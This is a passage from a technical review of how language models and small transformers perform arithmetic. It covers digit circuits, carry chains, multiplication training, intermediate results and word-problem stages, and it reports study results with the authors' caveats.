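The features come from a model trained to imitate Haiku's MLPs, so they might not correspond to units in an actual network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for similar features in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It found individual neurons that track the sum's ones digit, its tens digit, or remainders such as odd or even. Nikankin and colleagues had already found neurons of these types, and the newer study shows that they contribute to the output as parts of a traced circuit.

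### A separate circuit for each digit

The rules may also be more organised than a list of individual neurons suggests. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, sorted neurons by the digit position they respond to. A neuron that behaves similarly for 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 may be handling the units digits, because all three have 7 + 1 there. They scored how well each neuron distinguished such digit sums, and grouped the high-scoring neurons for each position into a circuit. They used three-digit additions and subtractions without carrying or borrowing.

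They then replaced one circuit's activity with its activity on another problem. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units circuit controls only the last digit, moving its activity from the second sum into the first should produce 573. The following table shows how often the model's answer changed to exactly the predicted number in addition:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
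|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

When the swap changed the answer's probabilities, the predicted number usually gained much more than numbers with other combinations of digits. This suggests that the model handles the digits at least partly separately. The swap does not appear to transfer carries, since swapping in a units digit that should have caused a carry mostly left the tens digit unchanged.

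These circuits are much larger than the one Nikankin and colleagues found. In Llama 3 8B, they include about 60 percent of a layer's MLP neurons on average, compared with 1.5 percent in theirs. Many of these neurons may be unnecessary, because a neuron can distinguish digit sums without affecting the result. Even with so many neurons replaced, the swap often failed, especially in the 70-billion-weight model.

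All three of these models read and write a three-digit number as a single token, so the separation by digit doesn't come from the way they split the text. Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, writes one digit at a time. Before writing the first digit of the answer, it had a large circuit for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens in only a few layers, and none for the units. This makes sense, since it can compute the later digits in later forward passes. Nikankin and colleagues had warned that their findings might not carry over to models of this kind.

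Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some of the "heuristics" are parts of digit circuits. A result that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 must end in 4 or 9, so a neuron for this remainder could be part of the units circuit. In a small survey of Llama 3 8B, they found a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. Other rules fit this explanation less well, because the range from 150 to 180 includes several tens digits, and whether a number is a multiple of 8 depends on its last three digits together.

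### One neuron, two descriptions

The circles described in the previous section are another way to organise the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but call this a partial view, because models also use many other kinds of feature, and some of the rules may be built on Fourier features. By contrast, Queloz and Beckmann describe the addition mechanism that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B as a "truly general and reliable algorithm", although they call Haiku's method for 36 + 59 a coalition of heuristics.

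The two descriptions can fit one neuron equally well. Take a neuron that responds most strongly when the result leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5, as 158 does. Its activity might follow a wave on the period-5 circle:

activity = cos(72° × (r − 3))

where r is the remainder of the result. This gives:

| Remainder r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

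The matching script would label this neuron "remainder 3" with a perfect score, because the fifth of results that activate it most are exactly those with remainder 3. The script doesn't use the other values in the table, but they also matter on the circle. When the remainder is 0 or 1, the neuron still contributes information by pushing in the opposite direction.

We therefore can't settle the dispute by looking at a single neuron's strongest responses. The groups that Feucht and colleagues found are better evidence of organisation, because the contributions of the neurons in each group add up to an arrow that points at the correct remainder. If the neurons were unrelated rules, we would have no particular reason to expect their contributions to fit together this way.

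### What would tell an algorithm from a collection of rules

Errors alone don't show whether a model uses an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama3-8B's imperfect accuracy with the robustness of a true algorithm, but a network can carry out a sound method imprecisely. An algorithm can also be limited to numbers of a certain size. For example, if a network represents numbers as angles on circles whose longest period is 100, it can't record the hundreds digit, however accurately it adds the angles.

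A better test would be to train a model without any sums that come to, say, 60 to 69, while leaving those numbers in the rest of its training text. Angles on the circles add the same way in that range as in any other, so a model that uses them should have a good chance of answering correctly. A model that relies on separate range rules would have had no examples to learn the rule for the sixties from. It might still get the last digit right from its remainder rules, and so answer 54 or 74 instead of 64. Researchers can run this test on models they train themselves, but they seldom know which sums a published model was trained on.

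The method a model learns also depends on what its training requires. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit representation of carries in a small model trained only on multiplication. It argues that this does not contradict the evidence that large language models use simple rules, because ordinary text never forced those models to learn to carry systematically.

Evidence that one mechanism handles every case would also be useful. Feucht and colleagues come closest to showing this, since the same neurons in Llama-3.1-8B add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Naganna and colleagues likewise found neurons used for problems written as symbols, code and stories. But a model could also reuse one collection of rules in many settings, so these findings mainly count against the idea that it stores separate answers for each wording. Stronger evidence would be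 a single short formula that predicts the activity of all the important neurons for every pair of operands, including pairs not used to fit it.

The two kinds of method may also coexist. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) raises this possibility for comparing measurements, and says its methods can't rule out exact computation. Its approach is still useful here because it specifies several candidate explanations in advance and tests how well each predicts what the model does, whereas Nikankin and colleagues derived their rules from the neurons they wanted to explain.

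The evidence for an organised mechanism is strongest for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. The circles found there do not explain the subtraction neuron that responds to multiples of 8, or division neurons that favour a few unrelated results. A collection of rules still describes subtraction and division better.

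## Carrying, multiplication and calculations of several steps

Most of the sums so far had two short operands and a one-token answer. Longer calculations are harder for two reasons. First, a digit of the answer can depend on distant digits of the operands. For example, 555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1000, so changing one units digit changes every digit of the answer. Second, a calculation such as (4 + 5) × 3 has an intermediate result, 9, which the model must use in the next step but not output.

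The detailed accounts of carrying and multiplication come from small transformers trained only on arithmetic. Most of the evidence on intermediate results comes from general language models, where the tracing is less complete.

### Chains of carries

People add from right to left, so they already have each carry when they need it. A model that writes its answer from left to right, one digit at a time, has to work out the carries before it writes the first digit. In 999 + 1, the first digit of the answer is 1 only because the units add up to 10.

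*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) studies a one-layer transformer that could handle single carries but not chains of them. It computed each digit of the answer from the digits in that column and whether the digits in the column to its right added up to 10 or more. In 555 + 446, the tens digits add up to 9, and the carry from the units makes that 10, so 1 should carry to the hundreds. The network checked only whether 5 + 4 reached 10, so it missed this carry and answered 0901 instead of 1001. Long chains are rare, and it still got 99 percent of problems right.

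Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that extra attention heads in a single layer did not fix this, but a second layer did. They trained 46 networks, most with two or three layers and about ten million weights, to add, subtract or do both. Each digit was a separate token, and the training data contained extra examples of long carry chains. Twenty-nine of the networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test problems. Five-digit addition alone has ten billion possible problems, far too many for networks of this size to memorise. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) compares its own two-layer models to a full adder, the electronic circuit that adds two binary digits and an incoming carry and passes on a new carry.

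From the networks' internal activity, the researchers derived a method that works from left to right. Each column gets a provisional carry T:

T = 1 if the two digits add up to 10 or more

T = 0 if they add up to 8 or less

T = U (uncertain) if they add up to 9

A column that adds up to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. The units column never receives one, so a 9 there counts as 0. The following rule combines a column's value X with the value Y from the right:

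combine(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

For 999 + 1, which the network reads as 999 + 001, this gives:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 9 + 0 | 9 + 0 | 9 + 1 |
| Last digit of the column's sum | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Provisional carry | U | U | 1 |
| Resolved carry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit of the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the hundreds and tens columns produce a carry depends on the units. The units do produce one, so all three columns carry, and the carry out of the hundreds becomes the leading 1 of 1000.

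To test this account, Quirke and colleagues divided each network into nodes, each a single attention head or MLP at one token position. In a five-digit model, they kept the 48 nodes they had identified and replaced the other 104 with averages. The model retained 94 percent of its accuracy on addition, compared with none when they kept 48 random nodes. In four models, they also swapped activity between problems to change only the carry that decided a particular digit, and only that digit of the answer changed.

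This is strong evidence that the networks resolve whole chains of carries, but it doesn't confirm every step of the method. The method should finish resolving the carries by the equals sign, but in the networks the resolved carry became readable two or three tokens later, when the model was already producing the answer. The outputs of some heads form three clusters that match 0, 1 and U, yet the patching experiments suggest that the model computes a simple yes or no for each column. The researchers also could not show that any single head picks out the column that resolves the chain.

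Subtraction has the same structure. A column borrows if its first digit is smaller than its second and doesn't if it is larger. If the two are equal, it depends on the column to the right. The answer is negative if the leftmost column has to borrow, and the network has to write the sign first, as in +196 for 325 − 129 and −004 for 325 − 329. Some of the networks that both added and subtracted started with the weights of a trained addition network. In one of them, 42 of the 48 inherited nodes were used for addition after the new training and 40 were used for subtractions with a positive answer, so most were used for both.

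General language models seem to share less between addition and subtraction than the small networks do. Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 most important neurons for each digit position in the two operations and found an overlap of about 19 percent for the units, 9 percent for the tens and 20 percent for the hundreds. The comparison with the small networks is rough, because a node there can be an entire MLP, and the two operations could use different neurons within it.

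There is also little reason to assume that general models carry in the same way. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, the tens digits add up to only 8, and the 9 in 95 comes from an estimate of about 92, which takes the place of a carry. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that carrying relies on a mechanism separate from their digit circuits, but they did not identify it. Quirke and colleagues say they don't claim that their findings transfer to the largest models.

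### Why the middle digits of a product are hard

When two numbers are added, a column receives a carry of at most 1. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* points out that carries in multiplication can be much larger and span several columns, and that each digit of the answer also depends on products of many pairs of digits.

Number the digits of the operands a and b from the right, starting at 0, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. Long multiplication then computes digit k of the answer, cₖ, as follows:

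ĉₖ = (sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

Here rₖ is the carry into the next column, and ĉₖ is the running sum, which determines both the digit and the carry. Take 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. The units column is 1 × 5 = 5. The tens column is 1 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 16, so the digit is 6 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 1 = 19, so the digit is 9 and the carry is again 1. The thousands column adds four more products, so its digit depends on 10 of the 16 digit pairs. For 9999 × 9999, the thousands column has a running sum of 350 and a carry of 35.

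Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. Both had two layers with four attention heads per layer, started from random weights, and wrote the units digit first so that each carry would come from digits already written. One was trained only on problems and answers. It got less than 1 percent of the products right, as did a version with 12 layers and eight heads per layer.

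The researchers first trained the other network on examples that included written steps. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 48 + 360 and the running total, 408. In each further round, they removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. By then, the network wrote no steps and got all 1,000 test products right. This technique, called implicit chain of thought, forces the network to do internally what it previously did in writing.

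The first network quickly learned the lowest two digits of the answer and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four in between. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of an operand and measured the effect on each digit of the answer, its middle digits did not respond to some of the operand digits they depend on. In the successful network, the responses followed the pattern that long multiplication requires. A linear probe could also read the running sum ĉₖ much more accurately from the successful network than from the first.

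### Storing partial products and fetching them later

The successful network splits the work between its two layers. In the first layer, each head attends to one pair of digits, one from each operand, and writes information about the pair into the residual stream at the current position. Different positions hold different pairs. When the network produces a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit.

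For the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015, the network needs the digit pairs 3 and 5, 3 and 1, and 1 and 0. It stores the first pair at the units digit of 5015. At the hundreds digit of 5015, one head collects the tens digits of both numbers, 3 and 1, and another collects the 1 from the end of 8331 and the 0 from 5015. Information about the pairs in the tens column, which determine the carry, is stored at the position of the first digit of the answer. The second layer reads all these positions when it produces the 9.

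Bai and colleagues describe the stored values as partial products. Strictly, a head that divides its attention between two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors:

output ≈ α · A + (1 − α) · B

A and B are the vectors that the head writes for the two digits, and α is the share of its attention on the first digit. This sum contains the information needed for the product, but a later part of the model still has to multiply the digits. The researchers inferred this scheme from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems. They did not test it by swapping one stored pair for another and checking that the answer changed to match.

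The successful network also represents digits in a regular pattern, unlike the other network. In its last layer, the even digits lie at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of another, parallel to the first. This matches the circles described earlier, because the position on the pentagon has a period of 5 and the choice between pentagons has a period of 2.

### An extra training signal

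If the first network failed because it never learned to collect the distant products, teaching it the running sum should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two of the heads in the second layer and trained the network to make its output z match ĉₖ at each digit of the answer:

L = L_LM + λ · average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)²

L_LM is the ordinary penalty for predicting the wrong token, and λ sets the weight of the extra penalty. For the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015, the target would be 19. With this signal, the two-layer network got 99 percent of products right without being trained on written steps. It learned a similar scheme of storing and fetching pairs, along with one head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

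Two layers are therefore enough for the task. The failure came from training, which produced a solution that ignored the distant pairs. The fix depends on a person knowing which intermediate quantity matters. It works for multiplication because ĉₖ has a simple formula, and Bai and colleagues leave a more general fix to future work.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication itself does not require distant connections. If a network receives the digit pairs in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 weights can do the multiplication. In this view, the long distances come from writing the numbers in a single row. That explanation doesn't make the task easier for language models, which read text as a row of tokens.

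These networks are also tiny, and their failure doesn't show that larger ones must fail. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with two billion weights that reached 95 percent accuracy after training on multiplication. They say that GPT-4 and a large Llama model fail on four-digit products, but both models are now old, and they note that newer commercial models may use a calculator. A model can also write out the steps, which this experiment deliberately prevented by training the networks to answer directly.

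### An intermediate result that is not the answer

Calculations with several operations pose a different problem because the model has to use an intermediate result instead of outputting it. After a model computes 4 + 5, the correct output is usually 9, but in (4 + 5) × 3 it has to multiply the 9 by 3 and output 27.

In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues traced a two-step calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt was a line of computer code, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku correctly completes with 27. In the attribution graph, a look-up feature for 4 + 5 directly raises the probability of the output "9", as it would in a plain sum, and also activates features that take 9 as an input. These feed a look-up feature for 3 × 9, which promotes 27 together with features for multiplying by 3 and for multiples of 9.

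Other features respond to the form of the expression, a sum that the model will then multiply. They strengthen both look-up features and activate another feature that seems to stand for "9, computed as an intermediate step".

This last feature could explain why Haiku doesn't answer 9, because its strongest negative effect is on the output "9". But the effect is weak in the graph, and the strongest influences against "9" come from error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the features fail to capture. The graph therefore gives a plausible account of how Haiku uses the 9, but doesn't establish how it avoids outputting it. It is also a single example, which Lindsey and colleagues call only suggestive of a general strategy.

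Researchers have also found intermediate results in open models. In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, MPT-7B and OPT-6.7B a few solved examples followed by a problem with three operands. They isolated representations of partial sums, such as 62 in 42 + 20 + 15, and studied how these influence the final logits. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama3-8B can solve such sums without adding 42 and 20 at the position of the 20. The two findings could both hold if the model forms the partial sum at the equals sign, after information about all three numbers has reached that position.

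### Mixed expressions in Qwen

In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in all 32 ways of combining three numbers with two of the four basic operations and a pair of brackets. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 48 layers.

To read a vector, the researchers inserted it at the equals sign of a blank problem, "0 + (0 − 0) =", and checked the model's output. If a vector from "3 + (6 − 2) =" made the model output 4, it contained the intermediate result, and if the model output 7, the final one. Operands were readable at their own positions up to about layer 30. From about layer 31, intermediate and final results appeared at the last position. The model therefore does not seem to work from left to right and store each result where its subexpression ends.

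What happened at the last position depended on the expression:

| Pattern across the layers | Forms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The intermediate result appears, then fades as the final result takes over | 9 | (a + b) + c, a + (b × c) |
| The two results become readable together | 16 | (a − b) − c, a × (b + c) |
| The intermediate result hardly becomes more readable | 7 | (a + b) × c, a − (b + c) |

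Only the first pattern looks like calculating in steps. The expression (4 + 5) × 3 belongs to the third group, although the graph for Haiku contains an intermediate 9. Haiku and Qwen may differ, or Qwen may hold the sum in a form that the blank problem cannot detect.

The attention heads fall into two main groups. Those in the earlier layers connect operators, operands and brackets with each other, and switching them off made the operands less readable. Those in the second group, mostly in layers 23 to 37, carry operands to the last position. Many of these specialise by operation. For example, head 17 in layer 32 helps with addition and subtraction, but has no effect or a harmful effect when an expression contains only multiplication and division. In Llama3-8B, however, Nikankin and colleagues found three heads that mattered for all four operations, though they only used problems with two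 operands.

To find out whether the final result depends on the intermediate ones, Li and colleagues turned to (a − b) + (c − d). Here the two differences became readable around layer 33 and the final result from layer 36. They then replaced the output of the 32 heads that mattered most to each of these MLPs with values from another problem:

| Heads replaced | a − b readable | c − d readable | Final result readable |
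|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| Those feeding the layer 33 MLP | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| Those feeding the layer 36 MLP | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Disrupting the earlier stage damaged everything, while disrupting the later one damaged only the final result, as we would expect if layer 36 combines two differences that layer 33 has already computed. But the most important heads feeding layer 33 carry b and d, which any method needs to get the right answer. The connections between the MLPs are stronger evidence, because layer 33 has the largest positive influence on layer 36.

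### One adder for numbers and variables

A calculation can also take several steps because the model first has to look up a number. *Assign and Add* traces this process in a small transformer that Exoo, Bietti and Sous trained on problems such as "c = 1, f = 17, a = 42; f + 19 = ?". The network has two layers with one attention head each, and it adds modulo 59, so sums start again from 0 when they reach 59.

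In the first layer, the head copies each variable's name to the position of its assigned number, so the position of 17 also carries the label f. At the equals sign, the same head collects the two operands, f and 19. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number labelled f and to the 19, and copies both. The MLP then receives 17 and 19 and produces 36.

The vectors entering this MLP are almost identical whether a prompt contains 3 + 4 directly or two variables with the values 3 and 4. When the researchers bypassed the look-up and gave the MLP the two numbers in this form, it got 99.94 percent of all possible pairs right. The researchers had left about 30 percent of the pairs out of training in every form, with and without variables. The network got 99.4 percent right in a test on such pairs, so it wasn't relying on stored answers.

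Part of this result follows from the design. The researchers removed the MLP from the first layer, so the network had only one place to add. But the design did not require the look-up to deliver numbers in the same form as a plain sum, which the network learned in training. A general model has dozens of MLPs and could handle variables separately.

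## How a word problem becomes a calculation

To solve a word problem, a model has to work out from the text which numbers matter and what to do with them. Mamidanna and colleagues found that a few connections in Llama3-8B are sufficient for a plain sum, but those connections are not enough for word problems.

### Setting up a problem and calculating the answer

To find out whether models struggle more with the operation plan or with the arithmetic, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, gave them four versions of each problem:

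| Version | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 |
| Calculation only | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |
| Set-up with numbers | The same story, but asking for an expression | 12 × (50/60) |
| Set-up with letters | Weng earns $x an hour and works for y minutes | x × (y/60) |

In a first test on GSM8K word problems, without writing any reasoning, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion weights were better at writing the right expression than at evaluating one they were given. When letters replaced the numbers, Llama-3 8B set up 45.7 percent of the problems correctly and Qwen2.5-32B set up 76.8 percent.

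When the researchers then let the models write out their reasoning, accuracy averaged over four models rose by 59 percentage points on the calculations, 18 points on setting up problems with numbers, and 7 points on setting them up with letters. Writing out the steps therefore seems to help these models mainly with the arithmetic.

The comparison somewhat favors the set-up, though, because an expression such as 12 × (50/60) is several tokens long. The model writes it over several forward passes, and each part it writes can help with the next. A short numerical answer allows far fewer passes. The result also depends on how many steps the problem takes. On SVAMP, a collection of one-step word problems, even the smallest Llama models did well on the calculations, often better than on the set-up.

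### The operation arrives before the numbers

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the two skills inside a single forward pass. They generated 3,600 short problems from pairs of templates that differ in one event. In one pair, somebody finds seashells and then either finds more the next day or loses some to the tide. The two versions can use the same numbers, but the first requires addition and the second requires subtraction.

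At the last token position in Llama-3 8B, the logit lens began to show words and symbols for the correct operation in layers 13 and 14. Information about the operands reached that position in layers 15 and 16, the same layers Mamidanna and colleagues had found for plain sums. The MLPs began to produce the answer around layer 18.

To check this order, Cheng and colleagues patched the vector at the last position from one story into an unrelated one. Suppose the first story requires 5 + 3 = 8 and the second requires 11 − 7 = 4. If the vector contains the operation but not yet the numbers, inserting it into the second story should produce 11 + 7 = 18, which answers neither story. The probability of 18 began to rise when they patched layer 13 and peaked at layer 14. From layer 15, the vector also contained the 5 and the 3, so 18 became less likely and 8 overtook it.

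The researchers then took the vector from a story written with letters, whose answer is x − y, and inserted it into a story that requires 5 + 3. The model's preference moved from 8 to 2. The story with letters had no numbers to transfer, so the model must have applied the transferred subtraction to the 5 and the 3. The swap worked about equally well when the two stories had nothing else in common, and it also worked for multiplication and division.

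These swaps need only transfer which of four operations to use. All the one-step subtraction stories subtract the second number from the first, so the experiment doesn't show that the vector contains a whole expression with its terms in order. Llama-3 8B answered only 16.5 percent of the two-operation stories correctly in one pass, and the researchers left it out of that part of the study. In two Qwen2.5 models, the operation also appeared before the result in one-step stories. In the 14-billion-weight version, the operation appeared around layers 29 to 32 and the calculation began at layer 36.

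### Finding the quantities that matter

In a longer problem, the model also has to identify which quantities the answer depends on. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Physics of Language Models* by training a 12-layer network with about 100 million weights from scratch on computer-generated problems. The problems are about things like the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. Every sentence defines one quantity in terms of others, the sentences come in random order, and many of the quantities are irrelevant to the question. To keep the arithmetic easy, all results are remainders after division by 23.

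Here is a miniature version:

X = 3 + 2

E = 3 + X

Y = X + 2

If the question asks for Y, the shortest solution is to compute X = 5 and then Y = 7. A model that computed everything it could would also work out E. The training solutions contained only necessary steps, and the trained network almost never wrote an unnecessary one on problems like those in its training data. It solved 99 percent of these problems, even though the researchers had kept the test's solution patterns out of the training data. A version trained on solutions of up to 21 operations also solved most problems that needed 28 to 32 operations.

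To write such short solutions, the network has to distinguish X from E before it writes about either. Ye and colleagues stopped the network at the end of the question, added the description of one quantity, and trained a probe to predict from the last layer whether the solution needs that quantity. The probe was right more than 99 percent of the time on problems of familiar length and at least 94 percent on longer ones. The same method did much worse on a network with random weights.

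The probes also detected which quantities depend on which others, before the question appeared and even for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant. Ye and colleagues consider working out all these dependencies a skill beyond what the training data required. But it may simply be useful preparation, because when the question comes last, the positions in the story cannot receive information about it.

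The network's mistakes support the idea that it plans. When the network computed an unnecessary quantity, the probe correctly labelled it as unnecessary only 17 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the type of problem. The error was therefore often present before the network wrote its first step.

This evidence comes only from probes, with no intervention to show that the network uses what they detect. The network also processes the description of E after the problem, so it might work out only then whether E is needed. The short solutions don't settle whether it does so earlier, because writing them requires only that the network pick one necessary quantity at a time, not that it have the full list at the start.

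### Four stages in the duck-egg problem

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, extended the account to a large general-purpose model and to problems with several steps. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. In their example, a GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The answer is her daily earnings, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars.

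They propose that the model gets there in four stages:

| Stage | What it produces for the duck eggs | Complete by layer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | Something is produced, two amounts are used up, and the rest is sold at a price per unit | 22 | Similarity, probes |
| Operation planning | (x − y − z) × u | 36 | Similarity, patching |
| Operand binding | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 | Similarity, probes, patching |
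| Computation | 18 | 80 | Similarity, probes |

The layer numbers come from comparing vectors at the answer position. Qu and Gomes used templates, which are GSM8K problems with replaceable names and numbers, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors:

similarity = (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. At layers 22 and 36, the vectors for problems from different templates became less similar, while those for two versions of the same problem stayed as similar as before. At layer 40, the vectors for versions of the same problem also began to differ. The vector therefore reflects the kind of problem first and the particular numbers later. Both kinds of similarity fell again at layer 80, where the model produces its answer.

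Before layer 22, a linear probe could detect whether a story word such as "ducks" had occurred in the problem with an accuracy of up to 0.78. At layer 22, this fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while operators became easier to detect. Accuracy for the operands rose from chance to 0.77 at layer 40. The probe still couldn't read the final answer at that layer, but its accuracy reached 0.93 by layer 80.

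The tokens for the ducks keep their own vectors after the first stage, so the model hasn't necessarily discarded the ducks. The result shows only that a linear probe can no longer find this information at the answer position. When Qu and Gomes instead probed the position where the model is about to start a written solution, they could read the story words again at layer 40, presumably because the model needs them for its first sentence.

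These probes and similarities come from 1,200 problems that the model answered correctly without writing any steps. It got 24 percent of the problems right this way, compared with 95 percent when it could reason in writing, so this evidence comes disproportionately from easier problems. The change at layer 22 was still present at the end of a written solution. The later changes were less clear, as we would expect when the solution already contains the numbers and the answer.

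### Looking for the operation plan

No probe provides direct evidence for the planning stage. To train one, Qu and Gomes would need the right label for each plan, but the model might solve the duck egg problem with either 16 − 3 − 4 or 16 − (3 + 4), which are equally good plans. They therefore patched between problems that differ by one operation.

One such pair concerns the price of a 60-minute phone call. In the shorter problem, the first 10 minutes cost $0.60 each and the rest cost $0.50 each, for a total of $31. The longer problem adds that the price falls to $0.30 per minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24. The researchers padded the shorter problem with a clause that didn't affect the answer, so that both problems were the same length. They used 3,763 pairs in which the model solved both problems.

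In one experiment, they gave the model the longer problem, replaced the vectors at all the question's tokens in one layer with those from the shorter problem, and let it write its solution. They measured the effect on the logarithm ℓ of the probability of the longer problem's answer:

ρ = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_long) / (ℓ_short − ℓ_long)

If ρ is 1, the model behaves as if it had been given the shorter problem, and if ρ is 0, the replacement has no effect. The replacement had its full effect before layer 22, but ρ fell to 0.21 by layer 36. By then, later positions had received most of the information they used from the question, so changing it had much less effect.

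The other experiment tested whether the model treats a solution as finished. Qu and Gomes followed both problems with the same written solution, which is complete for the shorter problem but lacks a step for the longer one. They replaced only the vector at the solution's last token. If the new vector reflects the shorter problem's plan, the model should go straight to its final answer instead of writing another step. This effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36, mostly because of what attention added in those layers.

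By layer 36, the last position contains information about whether the solution needs more steps. A simple "finished" or "not finished" signal could have produced the same result, so the position may not contain the full expression (x − y − z) × u. The experiments place the choice of operations in the expected part of the network, but they don't show what form the plan takes.

The boundary between abstraction and planning is also blurred in simple problems. SVAMP problems take one step, so the operator is most of the plan. When the researchers repeated the probes on SVAMP, they could already read the operator with 0.90 accuracy at layer 22 and 0.98 from layer 36.

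To study operand binding, Qu and Gomes patched between two versions of the same problem with different numbers. The effect of replacing the question's vectors fell from 1 to 0.62 by layer 39, then to 0.26 at layer 40. At the answer position, attention output had a brief effect in layer 40 and almost none in the next layer, which suggests that heads in layer 40 bring in many of the numbers. This happens halfway through the network, as in Llama3-8B. But some of the information about the numbers must move earlier, because the effect of replacing the question's vectors had already fallen by layer 39.

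### Distractor clauses since 2024

Adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer can make some word problems much harder for a model. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made such distractor clauses well known. In its example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185.

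Accuracy fell in all the models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, by more than 65 percent in the small model Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the distractor generally didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models probably imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason formally. A remark about smaller fruit might lead a model to subtract because similar remarks went with subtraction in its training data, just as a mention of a discount often led the models to multiply.

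Later models seem less fragile, although the tests differ. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested several on GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems in various ways, such as adding distractors. GPT-5 with medium reasoning scored 3.8 percentage points lower than on the original problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.2 points lower, and o3 scored 5.1 points lower. These figures average over all the alterations, so the drop from distractors alone could be larger or smaller.

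Singh and colleagues also had language models rewrite GSM8K problems with a new story but the same numbers and calculation, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. Accuracy fell by 2.6 to 6.8 points, which suggests that the models' schemas depend at least partly on the story. But they had filtered out some rewritten problems on which three older models all agreed, which probably made the test harder.

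Distractors still lowered accuracy considerably in Bengali. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), two distractors reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20 percent. *DAGGER* (2026) found that the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7 to 13.0 percent on one set of problems. Models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points, while writing about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. All these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how easily the strongest models of late 2026 can be distracted.

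### How a distractor changes the plan

Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't release their distractor problems, so Qu and Gomes made their own. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and the researchers chose one that was plausible but irrelevant. They also wrote harmless clauses, some of which contain the same number as the distractor in a purely descriptive remark. The table gives Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy:

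| Added clause | With written reasoning | Answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 24.1% |
| Harmless, without a number | 94.1% | 23.7% |
| Harmless, with the distractor's number | 89.8% | 17.4% |
| Distractor | 78.0% | 14.0% |

An extra sentence alone makes almost no difference. An extra number lowers performance somewhat, but with written reasoning, the distractor causes a drop about three times as large.

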